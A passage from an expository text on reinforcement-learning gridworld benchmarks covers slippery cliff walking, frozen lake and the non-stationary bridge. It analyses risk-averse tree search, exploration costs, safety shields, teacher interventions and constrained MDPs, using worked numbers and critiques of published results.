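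Once the ground is slippery, every action can move the agent in any direction, so no policy is free of risk, including the one that was safe before. An agent that presses left at the start can move right into the cliff, and one that presses up on the edge row can move down. Even a policy that never tries to reach the goal is at risk, because a long enough series of slips can take the agent from any cell to the cliff. On the small lake, by contrast, an agent can stay in the top row forever without falling.

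The ground is still firm on the first step, so the agent can leave the start safely. After that, staying further from the cliff makes a fall less likely but can't rule it out. A fall takes at least two consecutive slips from the middle row and three from the top row. If the three wrong directions are equally likely, each has a probability of 0.2 at p = 0.4, so two particular slips in succession have a probability of 0.04 and three have a probability of 0.008. At p = 0.8, the figures are about 0.004 and 0.0003. The path along the top row is two steps longer than the one along the middle row, so the safer path again takes more time.

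*Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* (2026) also includes backward slips, along with a chance of not moving. In its version, hidden weather determines which cells near the cliff are icy, and the agent has to infer the weather from noisy signs. The short route is comparatively safe in clear weather, but a detour through the upper rows is often better when there is ice.

### What a step is worth

The agent can compare a longer route with a riskier one only because steps and falls are both measured in points. With a penalty of 1 per step and 100 for a fall, saving one step justifies roughly a 1 per cent risk of falling, or slightly less if the fall also wipes out progress. Without a step penalty, a discount or a step limit, the agent would lose nothing by waiting, so the best policy on ground where it can slip sideways would always be one that never falls. Luo and colleagues make a related point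 about their version, where the step penalty separates the highest-reward path from the safe path more clearly than on frozen lake.

Many variants change the size of the fall penalty relative to the step penalty. The penalty for a fall is 50 in *Decision-Focused Learning in MDPs* and 30 in *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026), with a penalty of 1 per step in both. If the fall penalty were 30 on ground that slips sideways, the agent should stop waiting at the start once p exceeds about 0.72, instead of 0.83. The best policy at p = 0.8 would therefore change from waiting to leaving the start.

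The version with the 30-point penalty also makes the slip rate depend on the row: 2 per cent on the edge row, 80 per cent on the middle row and zero on the top row. The practical choice is between the edge and the top, which takes four more steps. Ordinary Q-learning favoured the edge. On the standard board it does so because its estimates ignore its own random moves. Here the slips are part of the environment, so its estimates include them, but it still favours the edge because it maximises the average return and gives no extra weight to bad outcomes. The paper's risk-sensitive algorithms add that weight, and at a high setting they favoured routes further from the cliff.

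Keplinger and colleagues keep the standard penalties but give a reward of 100 for reaching the goal. When the agent cannot slip, the best return becomes 88, because it loses 1 point on each of the first twelve steps and gains 100 on the thirteenth. Without a step limit or discounting, this change would add 101 points to the return of every policy that is certain to reach the goal, leaving their order unchanged. Their episodes end after 200 steps, however, so the bonus also favors policies that are more likely to reach the goal in time.

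### Many falls in one episode

An agent can fall only once per episode on frozen lake, but in cliff walking it returns to the start after a fall and may fall again, so one bad episode can outweigh many good ones. On the standard board, an agent that keeps trying to move right from the start falls on every move, and 200 moves would give a return of −20,000.

A return can also be used to work out the minimum number of falls. In Keplinger and colleagues' version, an agent that neither falls nor reaches the goal scores −200, and each fall lowers the score by another 99 points, so any average below −200 must include falls. The lowest averages in their results are far below that. One is about −1,594, which means an average of at least 14 falls per episode. It is hard to tell from this average how often the agent reached the goal, because the penalties for falling are so much larger than the bonus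 for reaching it.

Some versions end the episode at the first fall. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (2026) does this, keeps the penalty at 100, and gives each sideways move next to the cliff a 20 per cent chance of sliding off. Because an agent can fall only once per episode, the worst returns are much less extreme. On the standard board with ε = 0.1, ending the episode at a fall would raise the expected return along the edge from about −50 to about −36. The agent would behave no more carefully, however, and would now reach the goal in only about three-quarters of episodes.

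Ending the episode after a fall can also make falling the better choice. On the standard board, a fall never raises the agent's return, because the agent still has the whole route ahead of it. If the fall ends the episode, the step penalties stop too, and an agent that expected to need more than 100 further steps would get a higher return by stepping off the cliff.

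## The non-stationary bridge: choosing a crossing before the ground changes

The ground on the non-stationary bridge starts out firm and becomes slippery as the agent walks, whereas on the default lake and cliff it stays the same throughout an episode.

### The original board

In the version Lecarpentier and Rachelson introduced, the agent starts between two goals and is closer to the one on its right. Reaching a goal gives a reward of 1, and falling gives −1. The discount factor is 0.9, so a goal reached on the third move is worth 0.9², or 0.81, and one reached on the fifth is worth about 0.66. Keplinger and colleagues, who rebuilt the board for their toolkit, describe the left-hand goal as further away but less risky because fewer holes surround it.

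At the start, every move goes as intended. As time passes, a move left or right becomes more likely to carry the agent up or down instead, until each of these slips has a probability of 0.45 and only one sideways move in ten succeeds. Moves up and down never slip, so the agent cannot press away from the danger and let slips carry it along, as it can on the lake and the cliff. It moves sideways only when it presses left or right, so once the ground has changed it cannot pass between two holes without risking a fall.

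The parameter ε (epsilon, unrelated to the exploration rate in cliff walking) sets where the ground changes. If ε is 0, only the left-hand crossing becomes slippery, and if ε is 1, only the right-hand one does. Values in between divide the slipping proportionally between the two. The agent does not know ε, and the board looks the same at the start for every value, so searching the first snapshot more thoroughly cannot reveal which crossing will be safer.

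Choosing the wrong crossing can greatly reduce the agent's expected return. Suppose a crossing has two cells with holes on both sides, and a sideways move goes as intended with probability p. The agent gets across with probability p², and its expected return without discounting is 2p² − 1, which is positive only if p is above 0.71. When the ground is at its most slippery, the agent gets across once in a hundred attempts.

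### How RATS plans for the worst

Lecarpentier and Rachelson designed the bridge to demonstrate their planner, Risk-Averse Tree Search (RATS), which plans against an opponent called Nature. Without restrictions, Nature could make every move fatal, so RATS must assume a limit on how fast the ground can change. One example motivating this assumption is a glider in moving air, where conditions change gradually.

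The limit takes the form of Lipschitz continuity, which means that a quantity can change by at most a fixed constant per unit of time. For the transition probabilities it reads:

W₁(pₜ, pₜ′) ≤ L × |t − t′|

Here pₜ and pₜ′ are the probabilities of the next cell, for the same cell and action, at two different times, and L is the constant. W₁ is the 1-Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Moving 0.1 of the probability by two cells takes 0.2 units of work. A similar limit applies to the rewards.

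With a snapshot and a value for L, RATS chooses each move as follows:

1. It builds a tree from the agent's current cell, with a branch for every action, then a branch for every cell that the action might lead to, and so on down to a fixed depth.
2. It gives each cell at the bottom of the tree a value, using an estimate if the episode has not ended there.
3. It works back up the tree. For each action, it looks at all the models that the limit allows and takes the one with the lowest value. For each cell, it takes the action with the highest value.
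4. The agent makes the best move at the top of the tree, receives a new snapshot, and starts again.

The full tree grows exponentially with its depth. On the bridge, Lecarpentier and Rachelson searched six moves ahead, which was deep enough to reach the goals and holes.

RATS loosens the limit on change to make the worst sequence of future models easier to find. Strictly, the limit ties each future model to the one just before it, so nature's choice at one step restricts its choices at the next. RATS instead compares every future model only with the current snapshot and allows a difference of L for each step ahead. Nature can then push the agent up at one step and down at the next, even if the ground could not change that quickly. Every evolution that respects the strict limit also respects the looser one, so the simplification can only make RATS more cautious. Lecarpentier (2020), in *Reinforcement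 Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, does not measure how much more cautious RATS becomes, and expects any general bound to be too loose to be informative.

### One node of the tree in numbers

Suppose RATS is evaluating the action "right" in a cell with the goal to its right and holes above and below. In the current snapshot, the move reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and each hole with probability 0.1. If the goal counts as 1 and a hole as −1, with no discount, "right" is worth 0.6.

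To find the worst model some steps ahead, RATS uses a formula that shifts a share λ (lambda) of the probability to the worst next cell:

p̂ = (1 − λ) × p₀ + λ × p_worst

Here p₀ is the snapshot, and p_worst puts all the probability on the worst cell. The share λ is the allowance (L times the number of steps ahead) divided by the W₁ distance between p₀ and p_worst, capped at 1.

The formula works with any measure of distance between cells. This example uses the number of moves from one to the other, often called Manhattan distance. The goal and the two holes are then all two moves apart. The holes are equally bad, so let the upper one be the worst cell. Shifting everything there means moving 0.8 from the goal and 0.1 from the lower hole, each by two cells, at a cost of 1.8. If L is 0.45, λ rises by 0.25 with each step ahead:

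| Steps ahead | λ | Goal | Upper hole | Lower hole | Value of "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.325 | 0.075 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.775 | 0.025 | −0.6 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The same move looks attractive now but fatal four steps from now. RATS also subtracts a fixed amount from the expected reward for each step ahead, which the table doesn't include.

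Lecarpentier and Rachelson present the formula as an exact solution, but in this example it slightly misses the worst case. It uses part of the allowance to move probability from the lower hole to the upper one, which makes no difference to the agent. One step ahead, nature could instead use the whole 0.45 to move 0.225 from the goal to a hole. "Right" would then be worth 0.15, not 0.2. If the snapshot shows firm ground, all the probability starts on the goal, so none of the allowance is wasted and the formula is exact.

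In the experiment, L was 1. By the same measure of distance, that lets nature move half the probability from firm ground into a hole one step ahead, and all of it two steps ahead. The real bridge never gets that bad, since a sideways move still succeeds one time in ten. A conference reviewer of Lecarpentier and Rachelson's paper warned that L has to be quite small, or the set of allowed models becomes too large to be meaningful. On a board where everything happens within a few moves, L = 1 barely limits the models. The same limit also applies to every action, so RATS has to allow for slips on moves up and down, even though those moves never slip on the bridge.

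### The results from 2019

Lecarpentier and Rachelson compared RATS with two other planners. One, here called the snapshot planner, computes the best action for the current snapshot at every step, as if the ground will not change. The other has an exact model of how the ground will change and maximises the expected return, so its average return should be an upper limit for the other two.

They report each planner's average return and its conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 5 per cent, which is the average return over the worst 5 per cent of episodes. Each cell below gives the average return, then the CVaR.

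| ε | Side that becomes slippery | RATS | Snapshot planner | Planner that knows the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left | −0.026 / −0.81 | 0.48 / −0.90 | 0.47 / −0.90 |
| 0.5 | Both, equally | −0.032 / −0.81 | −0.46 / −0.90 | −0.077 / −0.81 |
| 1 | Right | 0.67 / 0.095 | −0.78 / −0.90 | 0.66 / −0.033 |

RATS always starts by moving left and the snapshot planner by moving right, because ε cannot be determined from the first snapshot. If the right-hand side becomes slippery, the snapshot planner averages −0.78. A fall scores no lower than −0.9, and reaching a goal within the ten-move limit scores at least 0.39, so the planner can have reached a goal in at most 9 per cent of episodes. RATS does about as well here as the planner that is given the future changes in advance. If the left-hand side becomes slippery instead, caution lowers RATS's average by about half a point. Its average never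 drops below −0.032 at these three settings, while the snapshot planner's ranges from −0.78 to 0.48.

RATS matches or beats the other two planners on every CVaR figure, but part of its advantage comes from the discount. The ground is firm on the first move, so the agent can fall on the second move at the earliest. The discounted penalty for a fall is 0.9 on the second move and 0.81 on the third. At ε = 0, the worst episodes of all three planners therefore ended in a hole, with those of RATS ending one move later. The CVaR shows that RATS protected the agent from falls in its worst episodes only at ε = 1.

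These figures also rest on only 96 episodes for each planner, so the worst 5 per cent are at most five episodes. Replacing one success among those five with a fall would lower the CVaR by about 0.3, more than twice the difference at ε = 1 between RATS and the planner that knows the future. The averages are noisy too, with a standard error of up to about 0.09, which is probably why the planner that knows the future comes slightly behind another planner in every row. That should not happen in the long run. The gap of 1.45 between RATS and the snapshot planner at ε = 1 is far too large to be noise.

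The results for ε = 0 do not fit the description of the board. According to Lecarpentier and Rachelson, only the left-hand cells are slippery at that setting. The snapshot planner always heads right, so it should reach the nearer goal with the same return in every episode. Its CVaR of −0.90 means it fell on the second move in at least 5 per cent of episodes. The planner given the future changes in advance fell just as early, although a firm route to the nearer goal would have been its best option. Some slipping must therefore have affected the right-hand side too. RATS might have given up more return at ε = 0 if the right-hand crossing had stayed firm.

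### Is this a robust MDP under another name?

Planning against the worst model in a set was not new in 2019. In a robust MDP, the transition probabilities may lie anywhere within a given set, and the agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed return. One reviewer of Lecarpentier and Rachelson's paper said the bridge setting was arguably a robust MDP and asked them to discuss robust methods and compare against them. Another named two earlier papers on MDPs with adversarial changes whose methods might compete with RATS, and was disappointed that the experiment included none of the methods from the related work.

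The published paper answers the conceptual part of the objection. It discusses both earlier papers and gives two differences from robust MDPs: the rewards may be uncertain as well as the transitions, and a limit on the speed of change determines the set of possible models. The paper does not add the experimental comparison. It compares RATS only with a planner that ignores change and one that is given the changes in advance, so the results show that preparing for change is useful, but not that RATS does this better than earlier robust planners would.

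Lecarpentier later concedes part of the reviewers' point. Robust MDPs usually rely on an assumption called rectangularity, which means that nature's choice at one moment does not restrict its choice at another. The strict limit on change violates this assumption, but the simplified problem that RATS solves satisfies it, so the theory of robust MDPs applies directly to the simplified problem. RATS adds a set of models that widens with time and a fresh snapshot after every move. One reviewer argued on similar grounds that the technical contribution was limited, and also wanted RATS compared with a brute-force solution of the strict problem on a small board. The bridge would have suited that comparison, but the paper does not include it.

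### Three boards with one name

Later experiments use the name for rather different problems:

| | Lecarpentier and Rachelson | Luo and colleagues | Keplinger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | Two, the right-hand one nearer | One, three moves to the right | Two, the further one with fewer holes around it |
| Slips | Moves left or right can go up or down | Any move can go in the opposite direction | Any move can go at right angles |
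| Change | Gradual, divided between the sides by ε | Abrupt, from p = 0.7 to a value between 0.4 and 1 | Abrupt, from p = 0.7 to 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 after the first move, or a steady loss of 0.1 per move from firm ground |
| Return | Discounted | Discounted | Undiscounted |

Luo and colleagues' agent has only one goal, so it only has to decide whether to cross, not which crossing to take. Their scoring also differs slightly from the original definition. A goal reached in three moves counts as 0.9³, or 0.729, rather than 0.81.

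Keplinger and colleagues keep both goals, and their toolkit can change the slipping on each half of the board separately, as ε does. In the benchmark runs they describe, however, a single probability changes for the whole board, so both crossings get worse together and the agent gains less by guessing which side will stay safe. They also let an episode last up to 200 moves, where the original experiment stopped after ten. They have continued to develop the toolkit, releasing version 1.1.0 in November 2026, and keep the code for the published benchmark under a separate label. A score from a newer version may therefore come from a slightly different board.

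### Is there really no safe policy?

Luo and colleagues explain that cautious planning has no clear advantage on the bridge because "no policy is entirely safe" there. The claim could mean that every crossing is risky, or that the agent is in danger even if it never tries to cross.

On the original board, any route between two holes is risky once the ground slips. An agent can still wait safely in some cells, because moves up and down never slip. If a cell has ice or the edge of the board directly above it, the agent can press up, press down to return if it has moved, and repeat this indefinitely. The 2019 results suggest that the first cell to the left of the start allows this kind of waiting. If there were holes both above and below that cell, RATS should sometimes have fallen on its second move when the left side was slippery, as the snapshot planner did on the right. Instead, the worst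 RATS episodes ended on the third move.

An agent that waits gets a return of 0, and waiting longer gains it nothing because the ground never becomes firm again. This return is slightly better than the averages of RATS at ε = 0 and ε = 0.5, but the differences are smaller than the noise. The planner that knows the future should average at least 0 if it can wait safely, and its −0.077 at ε = 0.5 is also within the noise.

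The version that Luo and colleagues tested has three rows of five cells. On this map, S is the start, H is a hole, G is the goal and the dots are ice:

```
. . H H H
. S . . G
. . H H H
```

The agent can wait here without risk, however slippery the ground is. If it presses only up or down, a slip in the opposite direction keeps it in the starting column, which has no holes.

Under the slip rule that Luo and colleagues describe, even the crossing is safe, because an agent that always presses right can only move right or left. It stays in the middle row and never enters a hole. Slips may send it back many times, but without a step limit it is certain to reach the goal for any p above zero. With a discount factor of 0.9 and their scoring, this policy has an expected return of about 0.17 at p = 0.4 and 0.729 at p = 1.

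The published scores do not match these rules. At p = 0.4, an MCTS planner that was given the true slip probability averaged −0.697. The worst possible score on this map is −0.81, for a fall on the second move, the earliest possible, so the planner must have fallen in at least 86 per cent of episodes. Sideways slips would make the crossing dangerous, but they would not explain the score either, because an agent that always chose left would still stay in the two safe columns and score 0. Either the board in the experiments differed from its description, or the planner failed to find a simple safe policy. The described board has a safe policy, so the lack of one there cannot explain why caution did not help.

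In the same experiments, RATS scored exactly 0 on completely firm ground (p = 1), so it neither fell nor reached the goal. It could evidently wait there without falling, and it did not cross even this ground because it planned for harmful future changes.

In Keplinger and colleagues' version, every move can slip at right angles, so a cell with holes above and below it is dangerous whatever the agent does. To wait safely, the agent needs a more open part of the board. RATS seems to have found one at p = 0.8, where it averaged −0.01 with a standard error of 0.01. A mix of goals and falls would have given a much larger standard error, so nearly all the episodes must have ended at the 200-step limit with a return of 0. At p = 0.4, RATS averaged −0.98 and fell almost every time. Either the waiting place was not completely safe, or RATS left it.

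This version also seems to have a nearly safe crossing. In the runs where p starts at 1 and drops by 0.1 per move, AlphaZero, a planner that guides its search with a trained neural network, received no notice of the changes in one condition. It averaged 1.00 there with a standard error of 0, so it reached a goal in every episode. A route between two holes on the second and third moves would have succeeded only about 72 per cent of the time, since p is 0.9 and then 0.8 for those moves. AlphaZero presumably took the longer way, past fewer holes.

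## Exploration and the cost of falls during learning

RATS and the other planners on the bridge started with a model of the environment. An agent without one has to discover where the goal and the holes are and how often it slips. In default cliff walking, one try is enough to learn what an action does in a given cell. On the lake, the agent needs many tries because the same action can lead to three different cells. The bridge changes over time, so what the agent learns on the first move may no longer be true by the fifth.

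### How often random moves reach the goal

At first, such an agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. The table shows what happens if it moves at random. Each attempt runs from the start until the agent reaches the goal or falls. The figures come from solving one equation per cell and ignore step limits.

| Grid | Chance that an attempt reaches the goal | Average number of falls before the first success |
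|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 1.4% | 71 |
| Frozen lake, 8 × 8 | 0.19% | about 520 |
| Bridge, as Luo and colleagues describe it | 3.6% | 27 |
| Cliff walking | 0.17% | about 600 |

On the small lake, the agent needs 72 episodes on average to see its first reward, and 214 to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. On the large lake, the corresponding figures are about 520 and 1,600. Even that many episodes take little computing time. A random episode on the small lake lasts fewer than eight moves on average, so 72 of them take about 550 moves.

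*Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) attributes the difficulty of frozen lake to the sparse reward and the slipping, which it says makes the goal hard to find. But slipping makes no difference to an agent that picks each direction equally often and is equally likely to slip to either side, because it still moves in each direction a quarter of the time, whatever the value of p. Slipping matters later, when the agent tries to repeat a route that worked.

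Random exploration soon fails as boards get larger. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 36 × 36 lake on which the agent moves continuously instead of from cell to cell. A third of the cells are holes, and walls force the agent along a route of 123 cells with 25 turns. PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains a neural network to choose actions, never reached the goal in 20 million moves, so every reward was zero and it had nothing to learn from.

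### What a table of zeros tells the agent

Q-learning usually starts with every entry in its table at zero. On default frozen lake, every reward is also zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so no update changes the table before then, even after 70 falls.

In the meantime, the agent's behavior depends on how it chooses between equal entries. If it chooses at random, the figures above apply. Some programs instead take the first action in the list, which is "left" (action 0 in the Farama Foundation's numbering). An agent that always chooses left on the default ice never leaves the left-hand column, where it slips up and down until it falls into the corner hole or runs out of moves. If it makes one move in ten at random, it reaches the goal in about one episode in 11,000.

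The first success changes one of the table's 44 useful entries, the one for the last move. The agent must return to that cell from a neighbour before the neighbour's entry changes, so knowledge of the goal spreads backwards one cell at a time.

In cliff walking, zero is a better starting value because every move loses at least one point. Suppose a Q-learning agent always takes the action with the highest entry, makes no random moves and uses a learning rate of 0.5. Its first step lowers the entry for the chosen action to −0.5. When it returns to that cell, the untried actions still have entries of zero, which is higher, so it tries one of them. Researchers call this optimistic initialisation because zero is higher than the total reward of any route.

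The same agent also rarely falls. A fall lowers the entry for the fatal action to −50 or less. In any cell beside the cliff, at least one other action always has an entry of −13 or higher, because entries that start too high decrease towards their true values without passing them. The agent therefore never repeats a fatal action. Only eleven moves on the standard board lead into the cliff, so it falls at most eleven times, compared with about 600 for an agent that moves at random until it finds the goal.

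Starting the table at 1 instead of 0 would have a similar effect on frozen lake, since no episode can have a return above 1. A fall would then immediately lower an entry, and so would every other move that doesn't reach the goal if the discount factor is below 1. The effect is weaker than on the cliff because slipping can make a good action look bad after an unlucky fall.

A penalty for falling also teaches the agent something before it finds the goal, but only where not to go. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a PPO agent on a lake with a 5 per cent chance of slipping, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling into a hole. Over five runs, the agent failed to learn the task and stayed in the safe area near the start.

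### Where frozen lake ranks

Conserva and Rauber (2022), in *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes*, distinguish two reasons an MDP can be hard to learn. The agent may struggle to visit all the states or to work out the best policy from what it has seen. Their software package, Colosseum, calculates measures of both.

The diameter measures the difficulty of getting around:

D = max over all pairs s, s′ of [min over policies of the expected number of steps from s to s′]

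The diameter is the longest average travel time between any two states, when the agent uses the fastest policy for each pair. If each fall on the small lake, with default slipping, returned the agent to the start, the careful policy that reaches the goal in 14 episodes out of 17 would need about 60 moves on average to get there. The fastest policy from start to goal therefore needs no more than that, while random moves need about 550. The diameter measures how quickly an agent could travel if it knew the board, which can differ greatly from how long it takes to find the goal in the first place.

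Colosseum measures the second kind of difficulty with the environmental value norm, which is the largest standard deviation, over all cells and actions, in the best achievable value of the next cell. On standard cliff walking the norm is 0, because nothing is random. On the default small lake, with no discount or step limit, it is about 0.43. That maximum comes from choosing "down" in cell 13, where the agent may slip into a hole or into the cell beside the goal.

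Conserva and Rauber also include "deep sea", an exploration task also found in the bsuite collection of tests. The agent dives one level per move and chooses left or right each time. A large reward lies at the bottom right, and a single move to the left puts it out of reach for that dive. Moves to the left earn a small reward, which can teach the agent to go the wrong way. If reaching the large reward takes N correct moves, random choices succeed with probability 1/2ᴺ, or about one in a million for 20 moves. Random moves are about as likely to reach the goal on the 4 × 4 lake as to succeed in a deep sea of six moves, and the 8 × 8 lake is about as hard as a deep sea of nine.

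Conserva and Rauber compare learners by normalised regret, the reward lost during learning, scaled so that 0 means the agent did as well as the best policy throughout and 1 means it did as badly as the worst. They test Q-learning, with a bonus for rarely tried actions, against PSRL and UCRL2, which learn a model of the board and plan with it. PSRL draws a model at random from those that fit its experience, while UCRL2 uses the most favourable one. If a table cell lists several figures, each is for a different version of the task.

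| Setting and learner | Frozen lake | Deep sea | Average over 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes, Q-learning | 0.78 | 0.01, 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Episodes, PSRL | 0.03 | 0.00, 0.54 | 0.35 |
| One continuous run, Q-learning | 0.77, 0.84 | 0.78, 0.99, 0.79 | 0.38 |
| One continuous run, PSRL | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.78, 0.99, 0.79 | 0.69 |
| One continuous run, UCRL2 | 0.01, 0.04 | 0.90, 0.99, 0.92 | 0.28 |

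Frozen lake is among the easiest tasks for learners that build a model. For Q-learning, it is about average in difficulty when run in episodes and much harder than average when run continuously. Part of the gap between frozen lake and deep sea comes from slow computation. Each learner had ten minutes to complete 500,000 steps, and PSRL and UCRL2 always finished on frozen lake but never on continuous deep sea.

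The Colosseum lake is also easier to explore than the default one in that it gives a small reward at every step and none for a fall, so the agent learns something the first time it falls into a hole. The low regret of PSRL and UCRL2 therefore doesn't show that they would find a sparse reward quickly. Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025) also found, in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, that tabular hardness metrics are poor predictors on their own for agents that use neural networks.

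### When falls count during learning

In a simulator, 71 falls do no damage, but if each one damages a robot, the agent needs to learn with fewer. An agent that starts with no knowledge can learn where a hole is only by falling in, so methods that prevent falls rely on information from another source.

| Method | What someone must supply in advance |
|---|---|
| Limit on expected falls | A signal that marks each fall |
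| Teacher that moves the agent out of danger | The cells near the holes, and a way to move the agent |
| Shield that forbids all risk | The holes, and every cell that each action can lead to |
| Shield that allows a small risk | The slip probabilities as well |
| Shield built from samples | A simulator that can try every action in every cell |
| Shield that improves during learning | The holes, and every cell that each action can lead to |

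The limit on expected falls turns the task into a constrained MDP, which keeps falls separate from the reward:

maximise E[sum of rewards] subject to E[number of falls] ≤ κ

Here E means the average over episodes, and κ (kappa) is the number of falls allowed per episode. If a fall ends the episode, κ is the highest acceptable chance of falling. The designer no longer has to guess how many points to deduct for a fall. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) applies the idea to a 21-cell cliff, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, a fall gives no reward, and a separate limit applies to the discounted cost of falling. The best policy there chooses at random between actions in some cells. Random choices are also needed on the small lake when the limit is strict.

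The constraint applies to the finished policy. Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* that many algorithms for constrained MDPs repeatedly exceed the limit while learning a policy that respects it.

### A teacher that steps in

Turchetta and colleagues add an automatic teacher that moves the learning agent to a safe cell whenever the agent enters one the teacher treats as dangerous. If these dangerous cells surround every hole, the agent cannot fall while the teacher is present.

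The experiment used a 10 × 10 frozen lake where moves went as intended 80 per cent of the time. Reaching the goal earned 6 points, and every other move lost 0.01. Each agent saw the whole map as an image, trained with PPO for 110,000 moves, and then had to cross without help.

| Teacher | Falls during training | Success rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,076 | 77% |
| Puts the agent back one step when it is one cell from a hole | 0 | 85% |
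| Puts the agent back one step when it is two cells from a hole | 0 | 83% |
| Sends the agent to the start when it is one cell from a hole | 0 | 0% |
| Switches between these in the best order found | 0 | 96% |

Agents that were sent back one step after a mistake found the goal but did little to avoid mistakes, because each one set them back only one step. Agents that were always sent back to the start never got far enough to find the goal. The best sequence began by sending agents back one step and switched to sending them back to the start once they had learned where to go.

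The table does not include the 30 earlier agents used to search for the best sequence. Each was trained from scratch, though they too learned under the teacher's protection. The table also excludes the finished agents' failures, which occurred in 4 per cent of episodes, so the zero applies only to training.

Turchetta and colleagues emphasise that the teacher needs to know neither how to reach the goal nor how the environment works. This is true of the part of the teacher that chooses between interventions, but whoever designs the interventions still has to know roughly where the holes are, as they acknowledge.

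The method would not work on the standard 4 × 4 lake. Both cells next to the start border the same hole, so both would have to be trigger cells. The teacher would then move the agent back every time it left the start, and the agent would never reach the rest of the board.

### Shields that block actions

A shield only blocks risky actions and, unlike a teacher, does not move the agent. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) describes the classical version, which blocks any action that could eventually make a fall unavoidable or leave it to chance. This guarantees safety but may block most actions when risk is widespread. On the small slippery lake, it would permanently confine the agent to the top row.

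*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) trains on data from a policy that stays within a safe set of states, and reports faster and steadier learning than standard Q-learning on FrozenLake-v1. The same problem limits this related approach, because on the default slippery 4 × 4 map, a policy that could never fall would produce no data about the goal.

A probabilistic shield allows a small chance of falling, up to a set limit. Heck and colleagues prove that no such shield can both keep every policy within the limit and avoid interfering with policies that already meet it. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two cells, each with a safe action and a fatal one, and the limit is a fall in half of all episodes. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one cell meets the limit, but one that takes it in both always falls. When the agent chooses the fatal action in the first cell, the shield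 has no record of what it would have done in the second. Blocking the action would interfere with a policy that takes the fatal action only in that cell, while allowing it in both cells would let an agent fall every time.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that a shield can guarantee safety from the first episode in MDPs whose safety-relevant probabilities are known. Test suites often supply these probabilities. MASA's *Bridge Crossing* tasks, which are unrelated to the non-stationary bridge, come with a full table of transition probabilities. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model for a slippery cliff automatically from the environment's code.

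A shield can also help an agent find the goal. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that PPO with a shield learned to complete the task on the lake with a 5 per cent chance of slipping, where PPO alone stayed near the start. The shield prevented the penalties that had led the unshielded agent to stay there. However, the shield already contained the positions of the holes, which the unshielded agent did not know at the start.

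### Building the shield while learning

If the slip probabilities are unknown, they have to be estimated. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample each action in each state up to 20,000 times in a simulator. They calculate a range for each probability and build the shield for the worst case within those ranges. In their tests, on other small environments, shields based on simple averages often missed the required level of safety when samples were scarce. The worst-case shields met it, but sometimes could not be built when there were too few samples. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, which is too few to measure a small risk precisely.

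The sampling involves many falls. The 4 × 4 lake has 44 combinations of cell and action, and trying each once produces nine falls on average, so 20,000 such rounds would produce about 180,000. The method moves the falls into the simulator, which helps only if slipping in the simulator matches slipping on the real ice.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) omits the separate sampling stage. The agent starts with a list of the states each action might lead to, but without their probabilities, which it estimates as it learns. The program rebuilds the shield at regular intervals.

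One of Brorholt and colleagues' five environments, "sinkholes", resembles a large frozen lake, with 400 states, several goals of different value, and holes that usually send the agent back to the start. With a new shield every 1,000 episodes, the trained agents averaged a reward of 57.1, and 3.6 per cent of their episodes were unsafe. With a new shield every 500 episodes, the average reward rose to 84.8 and the unsafe share to 4.1 per cent. They attribute the large differences in reward in this environment to the distance between the goals, which makes the result depend heavily on where the agent explores.

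The shield's lookahead distance can matter even more. In "crossroads", the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, each 100 steps long. Of the trained agents' episodes, 40 per cent were unsafe when the shield checked at most 75 steps ahead, and none were when it checked 100 or more. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for shields that lack a full model and normally check only a step or a few. Its method learns to estimate whether a whole sequence of moves will end safely, and it made training considerably safer on simulated navigation tasks.

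A shield that starts without data also cannot easily distinguish a dangerous action from an unfamiliar one. If it blocks both, the agent never gathers the evidence needed to unblock an unfamiliar action that is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on its random moves, which make up 5 per cent of all moves and can end in a hole.

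## What the agent is told when the ground changes

How hard it is for an agent to adapt to a changed environment depends partly on what the experimenter tells it. Keplinger and colleagues classify such tests by four questions: what changes, how it changes, whether the agent is notified, and whether it learns the new values.

On the lake and the cliff, the NS-Gym toolkit changes only the probabilities of moving as intended and of slipping. On the bridge, it can also change these probabilities separately for each half of the board. The holes, goals and rewards stay the same. The probabilities can jump once, drift during an episode, change several times, or take a new value for each episode.

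Keplinger and Mukhopadhyay's tutorial on the toolkit, *Decision-Making under Non-Stationarity*, phrases the last two questions as whether the agent detects the change and whether it knows the change. But an agent that receives a notification has not detected anything itself. Keplinger and colleagues use two separate programs, a monitor to detect changes and a model updater to correct the model. In their tests with notification, the monitor is always right, whereas a real detector would miss some changes and raise some false alarms.

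### One change, three levels of information

In the earlier small lake example, p falls from 0.7 to 0.4 after the first move. The agent's task depends on what it is told about this change.

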